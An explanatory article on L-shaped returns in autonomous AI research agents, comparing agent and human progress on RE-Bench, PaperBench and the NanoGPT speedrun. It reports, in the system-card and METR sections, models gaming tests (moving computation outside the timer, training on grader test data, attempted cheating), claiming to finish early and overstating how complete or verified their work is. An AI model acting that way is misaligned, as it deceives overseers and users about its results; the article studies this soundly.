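# L-shaped returns in autonomous AI research agents

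## What an L-shaped return is and how it is measured

An autonomous AI research agent has L-shaped returns when it finds most of its improvements early, with little time or money, and gains little from spending more. The pattern comes up mainly in AI research, where laboratories run agents on tasks such as speeding up the training of a language model. Human researchers tend to start more slowly on these tasks but keep finding improvements for longer. If this difference is real and lasting, a laboratory cannot replace its researchers just by spending more on agents, and forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors have to account for it.

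Suppose a training run takes 100 seconds and an agent has a week to shorten it. On the first afternoon, the agent corrects a few wasteful settings and replaces a slow piece of code with a faster library call, which cuts the run to 95 seconds. Over the next six days, it tries several hundred more changes and ends at 94.8 seconds. A plot of training time against the time the agent has spent drops steeply and then runs flat, like the letter L.

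Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, recorded a real sequence with some of these features, though the goal was accuracy, not speed. Over about ten weeks, a single agent ran roughly a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. A later stretch of several dozen ideas yielded little. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to published literature and let it make deeper changes to the code, while the underlying model stayed the same. They changed several things at once, and this was one run on one problem, so the case cannot settle which change mattered. But it is a reason not to assume that the model causes every flat stretch.

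The idea in its present form dates from spring 2026. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), who work at the AI-testing research organisation METR, compared an agent to a robot that picks the low apples quickly and cannot reach the high ones. Their plots of the apples left on the tree drop and then flatten, though they wrote about a tortoise and a hare rather than an L. A July 2026 METR study compared agents with human contributors on one training program and described the agents' curves as L-shaped.

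### Agents, harnesses and well-specified problems

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run experiments and act on the results without human involvement. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, computing power and instructions.

In Safdar and Saadeldin's harness, the agent began each pass through the loop by reading its own research log. It proposed one change, wrote down the reason, edited the code, submitted a training job to a shared cluster and ended its turn. When the job had finished, the agent kept the change if accuracy was higher than that of the best version so far and reversed it otherwise. The researchers point out that this rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, because it reverses any change that lowers accuracy at first, even one that would lead to a better design. They attribute most of the agent's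 preference for small, safe changes to this rule.

Nearly all the evidence on L-shaped returns comes from well-specified optimisation problems. Such a problem has a fixed measure (for example, the seconds a program needs to train a model to a set level of quality), a test the agent can run repeatedly, and a starting program from which the evaluator counts the gains. The choice of starting program affects the result. According to Cunningham and Shetty, an agent will find much less to improve in a program that other agents have already worked on than in one that only humans have optimised. Plenty of research, such as deciding which question to study, has no such measure, so a returns curve can't describe it.

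### Three shapes of curve

A returns curve plots the score an agent reaches against the time or money spent. When an agent has L-shaped returns, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. It looks like an L only if the vertical axis shows a quantity being reduced, such as training time in seconds. The invented figures below illustrate three different shapes, giving the percentage by which training time has fallen at each level of total spending.

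| Total spending | Plateau | Logarithmic returns | Constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| $2,000 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| $8,000 | 5% | 10% | 8% |

On a plateau, more spending brings no measurable gain, as with the last $6,000 spent by the agent in that column. With constant returns, each additional $1,000 adds the same amount, here one point. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds about the same amount, here two points.

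The logarithmic column is easy to mistake for a limit because its gain per dollar falls steeply. The first $1,000 adds four points and the next $1,000 adds two. The rate then drops to one point per $1,000 between $2,000 and $4,000, and to half a point between $4,000 and $8,000, an eighth of the initial rate. But each doubling of the budget still adds two points, so $16,000 would bring the total to 12 per cent. A steep fall in the gain per dollar is therefore no evidence of a limit. On an ordinary money axis, the logarithmic curve bends much as a plateau does. On an axis where each step doubles the budget, it becomes a straight line, whereas the plateau stays flat on both axes.

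Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, draws a similar distinction in economists' terms. He observes that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than humans or not do it at all, and infers that returns on agent spending diminish more steeply than returns on human spending. This could mean that agents have a lower ceiling than humans, if humans have one, or that agents have a lower elasticity at every budget, where elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by one per cent. In the table, elasticity is 1 throughout for constant returns, falls from about 0.7 at $1,000 to 0.3 at $8,000 for logarithmic returns, and is zero on the plateau. Cunningham prefers the elasticity claim because a ceiling concerns what agents would do at enormous budgets and is harder to test. The elasticity claim is also weaker, and both agent columns satisfy it once the plateau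 has begun.

Descriptions of the same data can differ on whether returns plateau. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that performance in METR's results roughly plateaus in the low thousands of dollars per run. METR itself described its newer models as showing something closer to logarithmic returns into the thousands.

### The expenditure horizon and the time horizon

METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a way to reduce a pair of curves, one for an agent and one for a human, to a single number. It is the budget at which both achieve equal improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better buy and above it the human is, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts it in its account of the proposal. Written out, with s_A(x) for the agent's score and s_H(x) for the human's score after spending x dollars, the horizon is the highest budget at which the agent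 still matches or beats the human:

sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

If the constant-returns column in the table represents a human researcher, the agent on the plateau has an expenditure horizon of $5,000, because that is where the human reaches 5 per cent. The agent with logarithmic returns has a horizon of about $10,900. Both horizons are finite, so an observer cannot tell which of the two shapes an agent has just from seeing a human overtake it.

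The horizon also depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If one point of human improvement costs $2,000 instead of $1,000, the horizon on the plateau doubles to $10,000, and the horizon for logarithmic returns rises to about $27,000. A small error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way where the two curves are almost parallel.

When the agent is ahead at every budget, there is no finite horizon. For example, the human in the table would never catch up with an agent that had constant returns of two points per thousand dollars. Evaluators then need another measure, such as the ratio between what the human and the agent each spend to reach the same score.

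A buyer who can use both the agent and a human should switch to the human when the next dollar spent on the agent brings no more than a dollar spent on the human would. Cunningham and Shetty build their model on this rule. For the agent with logarithmic returns, the switch comes at about $2,900, long before the curves cross at the expenditure horizon. By then the agent has delivered about 7 per cent, which the human would have needed about $7,100 to match, so the buyer has saved roughly $4,200. This calculation assumes that human work remains as productive after the agent has done its part.

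The time horizon is an older and more widely used metric, but it measures something different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. It is based on pass-or-fail results from many separate tasks and is expressed in skilled human time, regardless of how long the agent takes. A model with a time horizon of ten hours can complete about half of the tasks that take humans ten hours. Ten such runs on one problem won't necessarily produce a hundred hours' worth of progress, because the later runs may only rediscover what the earlier ones found.

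The time horizon also depends on spending, though less visibly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated models' 80 per cent time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks under different limits on tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first.

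### Measurement choices that change a curve

An agent's returns can be plotted against time or money. An agent that runs thirty experiments at once can use a month of computing in a day, so its curve looks much steeper against hours than against dollars. Time is the natural axis for someone with a deadline, and money is better for comparing the agent's cost with a salary.

**The cost of experiments.** Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 hours of graphics-chip (GPU) time, which a curve that counted only language-model fees would leave out. If experiments make up a constant share of the bill, leaving them out shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its shape, so a plateau remains a plateau and each doubling of spending still adds the same gain. But the expenditure horizon changes in the agent's favour, unless the evaluator also leaves out the human's experiments and they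 make up the same share of the human's bill.

AISI notes that a curve still rising when observation ends gives only a lower bound on capability. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs, some lasting about a week, in which 18 models tried to train a small language model in the fewest steps. The company's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days. The progress percentages in the table imply a starting point near 3,290 steps, which would mean that about half of the gain came on the first day. The gain per day fell steeply over the following week, but an evaluator who had stopped after one day would have missed the other half.

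A working definition of a plateau has to account for this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts the gain from the last doubling of the token budget into a rate per tenfold increase. It calls remaining growth weak when that rate is below one percentage point, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. The logarithmic column in the table above gains two points per doubling, far more than that threshold. The paper also warns that limits on turns, timeouts or poor handling of the agent's memory may cause an apparent plateau.

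An evaluator can record the score during a single long run as spending mounts, which gives a within-run curve, or start separate runs with budgets of, say, $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 and plot their final scores, which gives a between-run curve. The two curves can differ. An agent with an hour to work has reason to try safe changes at once, while one with a week has time for a slow experiment on the first day, so the early part of a long run may understate what a short run would achieve. Late in a long run, the agent may lose track of its past work as the record grows. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research tasks, gives this explanation for its finding that gains typically level off after about nine hours and that agents then spend a disproportionate share of computing on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. A fresh run with a clean record might avoid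 that plateau.

**One attempt or the best of several.** Best-of-k means making k independent attempts and keeping the best. It suits optimisation problems, where test scores identify the best attempt, but the curve should include the cost of all k attempts, so the best of eight $1,000 runs should be plotted at $8,000. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, counting a success if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.61 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on the *FrontierMath* problems. At smaller budgets on *FrontierMath*, the single long attempt did better, presumably because the short ones ran out of tokens before making much progress. The gain from splitting was also smaller for newer models. A plateau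 within one run therefore doesn't show whether spending the same money on new attempts would have produced a better result.

Most returns curves plot the best score so far, so they never fall, even if an agent finds a good solution and then spoils it. McFadyen and colleagues plot their curves this way. When they scored the first or last submission instead of the best in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

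Noise in the timings can also produce a small L when the agent has improved nothing. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on average, and chance shifts each timing by about half a second (one standard deviation). An agent that only times the program repeatedly will see a fastest time of around 99.2 seconds after ten tries, 98.7 after a hundred and 98.4 after a thousand, so the curve drops quickly and then flattens. Evaluators can correct for this through re-validation, which means running each claimed improvement many more times and counting only the average gain that remains.

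## RE-Bench and PaperBench: the first curves in which humans overtake agents

RE-Bench, from late 2024, and PaperBench, from early 2025, were the first benchmarks to show how agents and human experts progress on the same AI research tasks as they spend more hours on them. On both, the agents led early and the humans later passed them. The models in those comparisons are now about two years old, and current ones score far higher on RE-Bench. But laboratories that still use such tasks mostly report whether a model beats a fixed human score, not how the model's score changes with more time.

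### The design of RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents seven research engineering tasks that METR built so that a skilled person could make real progress in a working day. In one, participants speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, that is, trains an existing model further on new data. In another, they repair a model after someone has scrambled the table of numbers it uses to represent words. In a third, they use only small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. On most of the tasks, participants can run a scoring program at any time to see how they are doing.

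METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, then among the strongest public models. The agents used two harnesses. METR's own, Modular, is a general-purpose loop with tools. The other, AIDE, keeps a tree of candidate programs and develops the promising ones.

Seconds of running time on one task can't be averaged with prediction errors on another, so RE-Bench converts each raw result x into a normalised score:

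(x − x_start) / (x_ref − x_start)

Here x_start is the result of the starting program that every participant receives, and x_ref is the result of a strong reference solution that a human expert wrote. A score of 0 means no improvement, a score of 1 matches the reference, and scores can exceed 1. On the timed tasks, x is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving counts equally. If the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference takes 100, a participant who gets it down to 200 seconds scores 0.5. Of the human attempts, 82 per cent scored above zero and 24 per cent matched or beat the reference.

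### The kernel task

One RE-Bench task is to write a kernel (a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip) that computes a prefix sum, or running total, as fast as possible. For the numbers 3, 1 and 4, the running totals are 3, 4 and 8. Computing them in order is easy, but each total depends on the one before, and a graphics chip is fast only when thousands of its units work at once. The usual solution is to split the list into blocks, compute the running totals within each block in parallel, and then add the sum of all earlier blocks to each total. A good kernel also moves data to and from the chip's memory as rarely as possible, because those transfers often take longer than the additions.

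Agents running on each of the two models beat all nine human experts who tried this task. o1-preview wrote the fastest kernel, which ran in 0.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.67 for the best human's.

Several features of the task suit an agent. Fast kernels are usually written in specialised languages such as Triton, which many machine-learning researchers rarely use but which appear in a language model's training data. A test takes moments and gives an unambiguous number. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so an agent had time for many failures for each success. But the margin was under 5 per cent, the sample was only nine people, and a specialist in chip programming might well have won.

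### Two, eight and thirty-two hours

The main comparison gives agents and humans the same total number of hours on each task and averages their scores over the seven tasks.

| Total time per task | Result | Agents' total | Humans' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best agent scores about four times as high as the humans | Best of a few short attempts | Score two hours into an eight-hour attempt |
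| 8 hours | Humans narrowly ahead | Best of more short attempts | One full attempt |
| 32 hours | Humans score about twice as high as the best agent | Best of many short attempts | Best of four separate eight-hour attempts |

The agents did better when Wijk and colleagues split the agents' time into independent attempts of half an hour to two hours and kept the best one. Almost all of the agents' curve is therefore best-of-k, and it doesn't show what a single 32-hour attempt would have achieved.

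The human curve tracks people as they work for up to eight hours, but the scores for longer times come from pooling separate attempts. Nobody in the study worked on a task for 32 hours. The 32-hour score is the expected best result from four separate eight-hour attempts, mostly by different experts who all started from the same program and couldn't see each other's work. A laboratory could do the same by giving four people the same problem and keeping the best answer, but it would more commonly have one researcher work on the problem for four days.

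The 32-hour figure pools the work of four people, and one person working for 32 hours could do better or worse. She would read the code and set up her experiments only once, and on the second day she could build on what she had learned on the first. But the pool does well on the kernel task if any one of the four knows how to program graphics chips. A single researcher may also stick with a poor approach once she has started on it.

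Pooling also affects how fast the two curves rise. Suppose that eight-hour human attempts and two-hour agent attempts had the same average score and the same spread, and that scores followed a normal distribution. The best of four attempts would then be, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of sixteen about 1.77. Going from 8 to 32 hours takes humans from one attempt to four, a gain of 1.03 standard deviations, and agents from four attempts to sixteen, a gain of only 0.74. The human curve would rise about 40 per cent more over this range even though the attempts were equally good, because each extra attempt adds less than the one before. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution, so this calculation can't be used to correct the published result, but it does mean that the steeper human curve after eight hours is weaker evidence of human persistence than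 it looks.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is probably too large. The experts knew they had eight hours, so they may have scored lower at the two-hour mark than they would have in a two-hour attempt. Early scores in long agent runs may understate the results of short runs in the same way.

Agents also cost far less than humans for the same number of hours. An eight-hour agent run used about $123 worth of tokens on average, while METR paid its experts about $1,855 per attempt. Excluding the graphics chips both sides needed, the price of one human attempt would have bought about fifteen eight-hour agent runs. If the agents gained anything from the extra runs, humans would overtake them at a much higher budget than the eight-hour mark suggests.

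Wijk and colleagues say their agents may have fallen short of what the models could do, because tokens are cheap and a better harness or more spending might have raised the scores. Their other reservations are about ways in which RE-Bench is easier for agents than most research. Its tasks involve a few files and take a working day, while a real project may involve a large codebase and last for months. The goals are clear, and participants learn quickly whether a change has helped. An agent that matches experts on RE-Bench may therefore still do badly in a laboratory. The agents lost ground to the human experts after eight hours even though these conditions favoured the agents.

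### PaperBench and the value of keeping an agent at work

In the spring of 2025, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave agents a longer and less tidy assignment. The agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and has to reproduce its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original code. It submits its own code and a script that runs it. The evaluators copy both to a fresh machine and run the script there, so the agent can't simply type in the published numbers.

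Each paper has its own grading rubric, which the benchmark's developers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree that divides the replication into the paper's main contributions, then into individual experiments, and finally into single requirements that a submission passes or fails. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these requirements in total. Some concern whether the code for a step is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results agree with the paper. The score at each branching point is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A language model grades the submissions because a human expert needs tens of hours for each one. Checked against human grading, the model reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

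For the human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. They worked part-time over four weeks, and hours when experiments ran unattended counted as working time. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, but its scores mostly stopped rising after the first hour of a 36-hour run. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers that the humans worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4 per cent and o1 scored 26.6 per cent.

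Unlike the RE-Bench figure for 32 hours, the later part of this human curve follows individuals who kept working on one problem, so it supports the claim about human persistence more directly, though only for a handful of people. But the comparison favours the humans, because their score is the best of three attempts, while the agent's is an average over three runs. Counting the hours spent on the two attempts that ended after the first week would also push the crossing point beyond 24 hours. Participants could use ChatGPT and coding assistants, so the curve describes humans with AI help.

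The harness made a large difference. With a basic harness, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped well before its 12 hours were up, claiming either to have finished or to have hit a problem it couldn't solve. An agent that has stopped working has a flat returns curve for a very simple reason. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second harness that removed the option of ending early and prompted the model to work piece by piece. These are the average scores over all 20 papers, in per cent:

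| Model | Basic harness, 12 hours | Iterative harness, 12 hours | Iterative harness, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | not tested |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 26.0 |

For o1, the new harness added 11.2 points within the same time limit. Tripling the limit then added 1.6, or about one point per doubling, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true gain could be close to zero. So o1's curve still flattened with the new harness, but at a higher level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the new harness, whose prompts seem to have suited OpenAI's models better. Rewording the prompts could therefore change how models rank by their returns to time.

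Starace and colleagues suggest that o1 is good at writing a lot of code quickly but can't then work out how to improve it. The run times of the scripts that agents submitted fit this suggestion. They averaged five and a half minutes, out of a permitted 12 hours, so many of the scripts are unlikely to have repeated a paper's experiments in full.

Replication, however, differs from pure optimisation because the agent never sees the rubric and has no score to check. It can't try a change and keep it only if the score improves, so it has to decide for itself what is still missing. It also can't run ten attempts and pick the best without someone to grade them. Scores are capped at 100 per cent, for a complete replication, although o1 stopped far short of that. The humans didn't see the rubric either, so its absence alone doesn't explain why they went on improving when o1 did not. PaperBench adds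 to RE-Bench by showing that agents can lead early and humans overtake them later even without a score to guide the work.

Other researchers soon took the one-hour plateau as given. *PaperBench* recommends shorter runs to save money, since a 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which tested a new way of supplying agents with technical knowledge, used a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and capped every run at one hour for this reason. A one-hour cap is sensible for models known to plateau early, but it would hide any gains a newer model made after the first hour.

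### Scores on RE-Bench since 2025

Google DeepMind still runs RE-Bench as part of its safety testing. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the evaluators leave out the two tasks that need internet access and give the agent 24 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. They then repeatedly draw 16 of these attempts at random and record the best score, to estimate what 32 hours of agent time would yield. For the task of predicting settings for a larger training run, they use the average score instead, because the agent can't see its own score and so couldn't tell which attempt to submit.

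According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had a normalised average score of 1.04, and its successor reached 1.27 in a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. On average over the five tasks, the newer model therefore beat the human-written reference solutions, which only about a quarter of expert attempts had matched in 2024. It cut the fine-tuning script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks but did only about as well on the rest.

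Google DeepMind judged both models to be below the level at which it would issue a warning about automated AI research. The main limitation for measuring returns is that these results give only one point on the curve, at a total of 32 hours split into two-hour runs. They can't show whether the curve was still rising there. Because no run lasted longer than two hours, they also can't show what an agent would do on a second day.

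### Tasks with human-hour marks

Anthropic uses its own set of research tasks, and for several of them it has estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given result. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic gives these figures:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human mark |
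|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Language-model training, average speed-up | 17× | 34× | 52× | more than 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Time-series forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, top score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
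| Writing a compiler, tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview passes every four-hour and eight-hour mark and two of the three forty-hour marks, falling short only on the compiler. If the marks are accurate, this is a large advance on the agents of 2024, which were behind human experts after one working day.

The kernel marks trace a rough human returns curve, which also flattens sharply on this task. The expected speed-up grows from 4 to 200 between one hour and eight, a factor of 50, but by a factor of only 1.5 between eight hours and forty. A pass at the forty-hour mark is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since anyone who has passed the eight-hour mark already has two-thirds of the forty-hour speed-up. The flattening is uncertain, though, because the marks are estimates of equivalent effort.

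Whether a model passes also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 190 with the standard harness, narrowly missing the eight-hour mark. With an experimental harness, it reached 427, which passed the forty-hour mark and exceeded Claude Mythos Preview's result with the standard harness.

Claude Mythos Preview got some of its scores by exploiting flaws in the tests. On the training task, it moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured little more than looking up the answer. On the forecasting task, it found the data that the grader used for testing and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, and human reviewers checked every top score. Without such checks, a late jump in an agent's returns curve could mean that the agent had found a flaw in the test.

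The same card describes a session in everyday use in which Claude Mythos Preview ran out of ideas. A user had asked it to speed up a program, and it ended the session with about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code in the hope of a lucky timing. Its notes put the stable median at about 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded a chance reading of 7.473 as a new best, an apparent gain of 1.4 per cent. Anthropic chose this single session because it illustrated a weakness, so it can't show how often agents do this. But the agent clearly kept running experiments after its real progress had ended, and without re-validation the curve would have kept falling slightly.

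An outside partner ran a test that came closer to a real research problem, giving Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution rests on five key insights. The model found four, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers had no direct human baseline, so they extrapolated from a simplified version of the task and estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, build and test the four. The model missed the fifth partly for lack of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers also warned that the task was unusually well suited to automation because it had a clear scope and a fast, reliable signal of success. Wijk and colleagues had made a similar point about RE-Bench.

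By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tasks. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them, so the results no longer had much influence on the company's risk decisions. Yet the card concludes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff, as the July card had concluded about Claude Opus 5. That judgement now rests mainly on how the models perform in the company's daily work, where employees have seen Claude Mythos 5.1 state guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, leave important claims unverified and exaggerate how complete its work is.

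## The NanoGPT speedrun: human and agent returns on one problem

RE-Bench and PaperBench follow human experts for a few days at most. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has almost two years of recorded human progress, and an evaluator can start an agent from any point in that history. In July 2026, METR used the contest to compare how much progress agents and people make for the same money. Its best agents made the program 1 to 1.5 per cent faster in runs that could cost up to $10,000. By METR's rough estimate, human contributors would have gained about 4 per cent for that sum.

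### The contest and its records

Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on text from the web, using a machine with eight H100 graphics chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text it wasn't trained on, falls to 3.28. Contestants can change almost everything else, including the model's architecture, the training schedule and the low-level code. The list of records, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, begins with a time of 45 minutes on 28 May 2024. By April 2026, contributors had set 82 records and brought the time below a minute and a half.

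Each record is a new version of the same public program, so contributors build on one another's work. Identical machines can differ in speed by as much as a typical gain, so a contributor first times the current record on their own machine and then claims only the improvement over that time. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same program took 86.74 seconds on a contributor's machine. The contributor's changes cut that to 86.22 seconds. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second improvement and subtracted it from the official record, which became 85.58 seconds.

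In an April note, METR (2026) graded the first 77 records by depth. Shallow changes tune a setting or adopt a library, moderate ones take some expertise, and deep ones involve a new idea or a transfer from another field. The top grade, breakthrough, is for new research that others later used widely, such as the Muon optimiser.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. For each table of weights the change is itself a table, and it usually pushes much harder in some directions than in others. Muon evens out these sizes. One version, in code that Prime Intellect published, repeatedly replaces each size s with

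2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

which moves it towards 1. A size of 0.5 becomes 0.83 and then almost exactly 1, while a size of 0.1 takes four steps to reach 0.97. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, or by 21 per cent, as Cunningham and Shetty report, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

Human contributors kept finding new ideas long after the easy gains were gone. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one that came from inspecting the model. Several of its attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, did little except attend to the previous word. Attention uses a lot of compute for such a simple task, so the program now has a small module for it. In January 2026, another contributor invented a form of attention that works on pairs of heads, which cut the training time by 3.1 per cent.

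But most of the speed-up came from simpler changes. According to METR, shallow and moderate changes together made the program about 21 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 31 times. Speed-ups multiply, so deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5, including a factor of 1.26 from Muon alone. One record gained 30 per cent largely by moving to a newly released library. An agent limited to shallow and moderate changes could therefore have made the program much faster than it was at the 2024 starting point.

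Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a human, and METR graded none of the four as deep. A system from the company Hiverge replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 per cent. Locus, from Intology, merged two operations on the graphics chip, for about 0.9 per cent. Aster improved the way a kernel reads memory. Station, from Dualverse AI, changed the learning-rate schedule and added a stage of training on short sequences. It also found that the compiled program was silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that humans had missed for months.

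The AI systems' gains are ordinary in size for the period. Since record 19, in January 2025, the average record has cut the time by about 1.3 per cent, and none has cut it by more than 8. Muon cut it by 21 per cent, but that was the third record, set when training still took half an hour. The evidence that agents' ideas are shallower is also weak. About a third of the records after the first 20 rest on ideas invented in the speedrun itself, while all four AI records borrowed or adapted existing ones. If AI systems were as inventive as the other contributors, four records would still all lack an invention about 20 per cent of the time. METR also considers four cases too few to show that agents are shallower. The teams did not disclose how much computing they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the work.

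### What human progress costs

Nobody logged the hours that went into the speedrun, so METR estimated them. It began by interviewing two prolific contributors about six of their records. The last column shows the hours they reported divided by the size of the gain.

| Record | Cut in training time | Reported hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
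| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The second source was an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the code changes, discussions and timing logs for each record and estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent. For the six records in the table, it estimated about 90 hours in total, while the contributors reported 142. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the two totals, which raised the average to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1 per cent, which METR rounded to $2,500.

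The correction factor is based on only six records, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone means the cost could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1 per cent. The judge's estimates for single records also agree poorly with the contributors' own. For record 46, the judge estimated about 7 hours of work because the code change was small, but the contributor had spent 40 hours reading papers and running experiments.

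Since record 19, the cost of cutting training time by a further 1 per cent has stayed about the same. Contributors cut the time by 57 per cent over this period, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1 per cent, for an estimated $200,000 of labour. The judge's estimates per record show no upward trend, even though METR told the judge that later versions of the program take longer to understand. The two contributors had the same impression, saying that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find but that their own tools and intuition had improved.

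METR relates this to an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on research and growth:

(dA/dt) / A = R · A^(−β)

Here A is the program's speed, R is the research effort per unit of time, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as speed rises. The effort needed for a 1 per cent gain is proportional to A^β, so each doubling of speed multiplies that effort by 2^β. If β were 1, a 1 per cent gain would have taken twice as much effort at 1.5 minutes as at 3 minutes. METR found that it took about the same effort at both, so β is close to zero, and the human curve keeps its slope over this range. The data are too noisy to exclude a small positive value. For example, a 20 per cent rise in effort would put β at about 0.26 and would be hard to detect.

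METR doubts that the cost of a 1 per cent gain is stable over a wider range. Before record 19, it was only about $200 in contributors' time. METR attributes this to imported ideas, whose inventors had already done the expensive work elsewhere.

Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours exploring before he found anything useful. The paired-heads idea behind record 58 was one of about 30 that a contributor tried over three days, and most of the others failed. An agent that discards most of its experiments is therefore like a human contributor in that respect. The contributors also didn't need much hardware. Each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on graphics chips across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

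### What the agents found

METR gave six models one long run each, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. All started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips, up to five days, and a $10,000 budget for chips and model fees. It could run experiments in parallel and score its programs any number of times. METR advised the agents to screen ideas with a few timings and confirm the promising ones with eight. To keep the agents from stopping early, the harness prompted them to continue until they reached a large token limit.

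Agents had tried to cheat in earlier trials, so METR moved the timer and the final test into files the agents couldn't edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. After the runs, it re-validated the results, timing every apparent improvement more than 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recorded steady progress during their runs, but it came from lucky timings. On re-validation, their final programs were no faster than the one they started from. Their expenditure horizons, the budgets at which a human would catch up with them, are zero. The other four models made real gains. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, which gives it a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent, which gives it a horizon of $3,300. The lowest horizon among the four was $600.

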